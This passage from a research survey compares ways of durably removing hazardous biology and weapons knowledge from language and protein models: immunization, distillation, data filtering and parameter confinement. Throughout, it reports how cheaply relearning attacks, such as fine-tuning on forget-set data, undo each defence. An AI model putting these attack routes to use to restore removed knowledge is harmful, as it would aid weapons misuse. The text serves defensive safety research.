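With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. A learning rate above 0.02 makes $x$ grow without limit. At 0.01, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ shrinks by 1% a step, so 37% of it remains after 100 steps. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, and earlier immunization methods tried to make it large.

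Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that a large $\kappa$ is not enough. If the attacker in the example happens to start at $y = 0$, one step finishes the job, although $\kappa$ is still 100. Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to put the released model on a plateau, where the loss on hazardous text has a small gradient $g$. It takes one trial step of length $\rho$ in the attacker's direction and penalises the improvement:

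$$L(\theta) - L\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert g\rVert$$

In a separate experiment on models trained to refuse harmful requests, the plateau term reduced harmful answers more than the condition-number term did. After an attack, 23.9% of the model's answers were harmful with neither term, 20.1% with the condition-number term alone, 10.4% with the plateau term alone, and 3.7% with both.

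For unlearning, Nguyen and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B with negative preference optimisation, with and without the BECON defence, and then trained it on samples from the WMDP biology forget set. Both versions began at about 26% accuracy on the biology questions. After relearning on 60 samples, accuracy rose to 63% without BECON, roughly the level of the unedited Zephyr-7B, and to 36% with it. The paper reports these results as effectiveness, defined as 1 minus accuracy.

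That difference is large, but an attack using 60 samples is small. Nguyen and colleagues tested much heavier attacks on a refusal-trained Llama 2 7B. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after a number of passes through the attacker's data. RepNoise is an older defence that is meant to turn the model's activations on harmful text into noise.

| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
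| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

By 100 passes the three are nearly level. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also lowered the Llama model's scores by 4.6 points on a school science test and 3.7 on a common-sense test, though by only 0.5 on MMLU. They give no such figures for the unlearned Zephyr model alongside its relearning results, so the effect on that model's scores is unclear.

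Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this ceiling. They built a defence that multiplies a few of a weight matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss curves so sharply that training is stable only at tiny learning rates. They then proved that an attacker who understands a defence of this general kind can restore fast training by adding layers too, with extra work that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They also doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, because a flatter loss lets the attacker take larger steps.

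### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first asked whether a perfect edit of a model's outputs would last. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. They also trained an "oracle" on the English half alone. The oracle's predictions are exactly those of a model that never learned Korean, which ELM and the Harry Potter method have to estimate.

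They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. As a control, they trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs. They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the control learned it at about the oracle's pace. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

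So even an ideal anchor doesn't make an edit last. The bilingual model needed only small changes to stop predicting Korean, and most of what it had learned could stay in its weights, where further training could reconnect it. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher model. A student that starts from random weights knows no Korean. If it learns only from the teacher's probabilities and these contain no Korean, nothing in its training rewards it for learning any.

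A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used edited models as teachers. They edited the bilingual and arithmetic models with gradient difference, RMU, and a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, then distilled each edited model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned much more slowly than the edited models, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

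The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, while the maximum-uncertainty teacher had kept 80% and got 1.3% right. A student can inherit its teacher's faults as well as its skills, so if an edited model still states an erased fact in a paraphrase, as happened with the fictional author who writes in English, distillation could well pass that on.

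Training a student from scratch costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the edited model itself, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely random. Values in between keep part of the old weights, so repair is quicker, but more of the suppressed knowledge may survive. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

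Many companies already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the hazardous knowledge in the large model first would add little cost. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but the clearest evidence comes from removing Korean and multiplication, which are much easier to separate from the rest of a small model's training than virology is from medicine.

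### Leaving the knowledge out

Distillation tries to reproduce what a model would have been like if it had never seen the hazardous text. The direct way is to remove that text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology with a filter in two stages:

1. Search every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Keep any document with fewer than two of these terms.
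2. Pass the rest to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples, and discard the documents it judges hazardous.

The first stage needs only a text search and cleared more than 90% of documents, so the filter used less than 1% of the compute for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

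Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so the researchers used 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second test, they removed the list of options and scored each possible answer separately. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the first test and no better than chance on the second, with no visible loss of general ability.

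The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text from the forget set, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left their hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that turns activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction.

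Rosati and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since they trained a filtered model from this series to above 60% in only 126 steps. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Their filtered model scored 40.8% before any extra training, less than the longest-option rule achieves on the full set, so some of its later progress could have come from learning such tricks. They also used a slightly higher learning rate. Still, the two results differ too much for "10,000 steps" to be a general measure of the model's resistance.

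Filtering has a more basic limit, which is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and showed each model the relevant abstract with the question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied abstract together. (A person who has the right paper can also read it without a model, so how much help this gives an attacker is debatable.)

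Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their chosen filter lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% without significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points, and filtering removed a third of that margin. They left resistance to further training for future work.

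Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose a filter. Of their classifiers, a large model given written instructions was the best at recognising hazardous documents in a synthetic test set. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones.

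### A test on protein models

A protein language model reads a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to predict the ones that have been hidden. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and their main safeguard is filtering the training data. In October 2026, a group led from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published the most direct test of how long this safeguard lasts, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The group trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

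The filter mainly limited performance on viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. In one test, models rank mutations by how much they change a protein's function. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. If this trend continued, the effect would be greater still in larger models, where filtering matters most.

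The losses varied widely between virus families, though. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss in the mutation test. A filter that covers every virus may therefore have little effect on a model's skill with a particular one. Maiwald and colleagues also stress that these tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

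Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used for pretraining. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost under $80. Even training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap in the mutation test, so an attacker may be able to recover part of the lost performance without the withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable, and suggest also controlling access to the models or to the relevant data.

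Scale AI reports a similar concern. Its joint work with several universities found that hazardous knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

A filter has to label every document correctly, and often can't. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that when O'Brien's classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their alternative, developed largely at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, lets the model train on hazardous text but tries to control where in the model the knowledge is stored.

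They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge to be removed, and treat three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled hazardous, only the reserved parameters change.
- On text labelled harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On text with no clear label, the whole model trains as usual.

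After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because hazardous text that ends up in the third group still mostly changes the reserved parameters. These parameters already predict such text best, so they tend to receive the training signal. In tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the hazardous knowledge leaked into the rest of the model as model size increased.

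Shilov and colleagues tried the method on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Reaching a given level of general ability took 6% more compute than normal training. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to read before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
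|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million |
| Confinement to reserved parameters | 92 million |

Confinement therefore matched the strict filter's durability. It also struck a better balance than either filter between removing biology and keeping related subjects. One training run yields both a model with the knowledge and a model without it, which is useful for a company that wants to serve vetted researchers. But the test removed all of biology, a far broader subject than the dangerous part of virology, and used a model that is tiny by current standards.

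*Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the forerunner of this method, reports the largest test among these sources. The test used a 700-million-parameter model and sent only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to the reserved parameters. After deletion and retraining on virology text, the loss on WMDP's biology texts was still 0.182 higher than normal, compared with 0.032 higher on general web text. The effect therefore reached well beyond the 20 tokens.

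*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move the knowledge after pretraining instead. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only the router and a set of removable experts. Those experts are then excluded from training on general text, which should make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay. But the attention layers and other shared parts stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge they hold would remain.

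### Cost, durability and precision

Filtering and confinement require few extra resources from a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway, but they are nearly useless to one who already has a finished model. Immunization and distillation both suit a developer with a finished model, though distillation takes far more resources unless the developer already planned to distill the model.

| Approach | Extra cost | Durability | Precision |
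|---|---|---|---|
| Training against relearning | Further training of a finished model | Gives way to longer training or a higher learning rate | Some loss on general tests |
| Distillation | 60% to 80% of retraining, with partial noise | Close to filtering in small models | Depends on the edit being copied |
| Filtering | Under 1% of pretraining compute | Best at large scale, but one test broke it in 126 steps | Discards much harmless text |
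| Confinement | About 6% more pretraining compute | Equal to strict filtering in one small model | Tolerates labelling errors |

Durability looks less impressive when measured in dollars than in training steps. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts the training of one of O'Brien's models at about 23,000 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), or roughly $76,000 at the rate Maiwald and colleagues use for rented chips. They estimate that one of O'Brien's 10,000-step attacks costs about $50. Filtering makes an attack at least ten times as expensive as unlearning does, but this only raises the cost from almost nothing to about $50.

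The attacker may lack the training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text on weapons would be hard to assemble and could cost tens of thousands of dollars, since even the far milder WMDP material was expensive to produce. This is plausible for expert knowledge that few people have written down, but much less so for protein sequences, since most of them are in public databases.

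Developers say they filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues name two released biological models, of which Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins. For general language models, O'Brien and colleagues list statements from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic about filtering harmful content from pretraining data. As of August 2025, none of these statements specified precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked that the filter worked.
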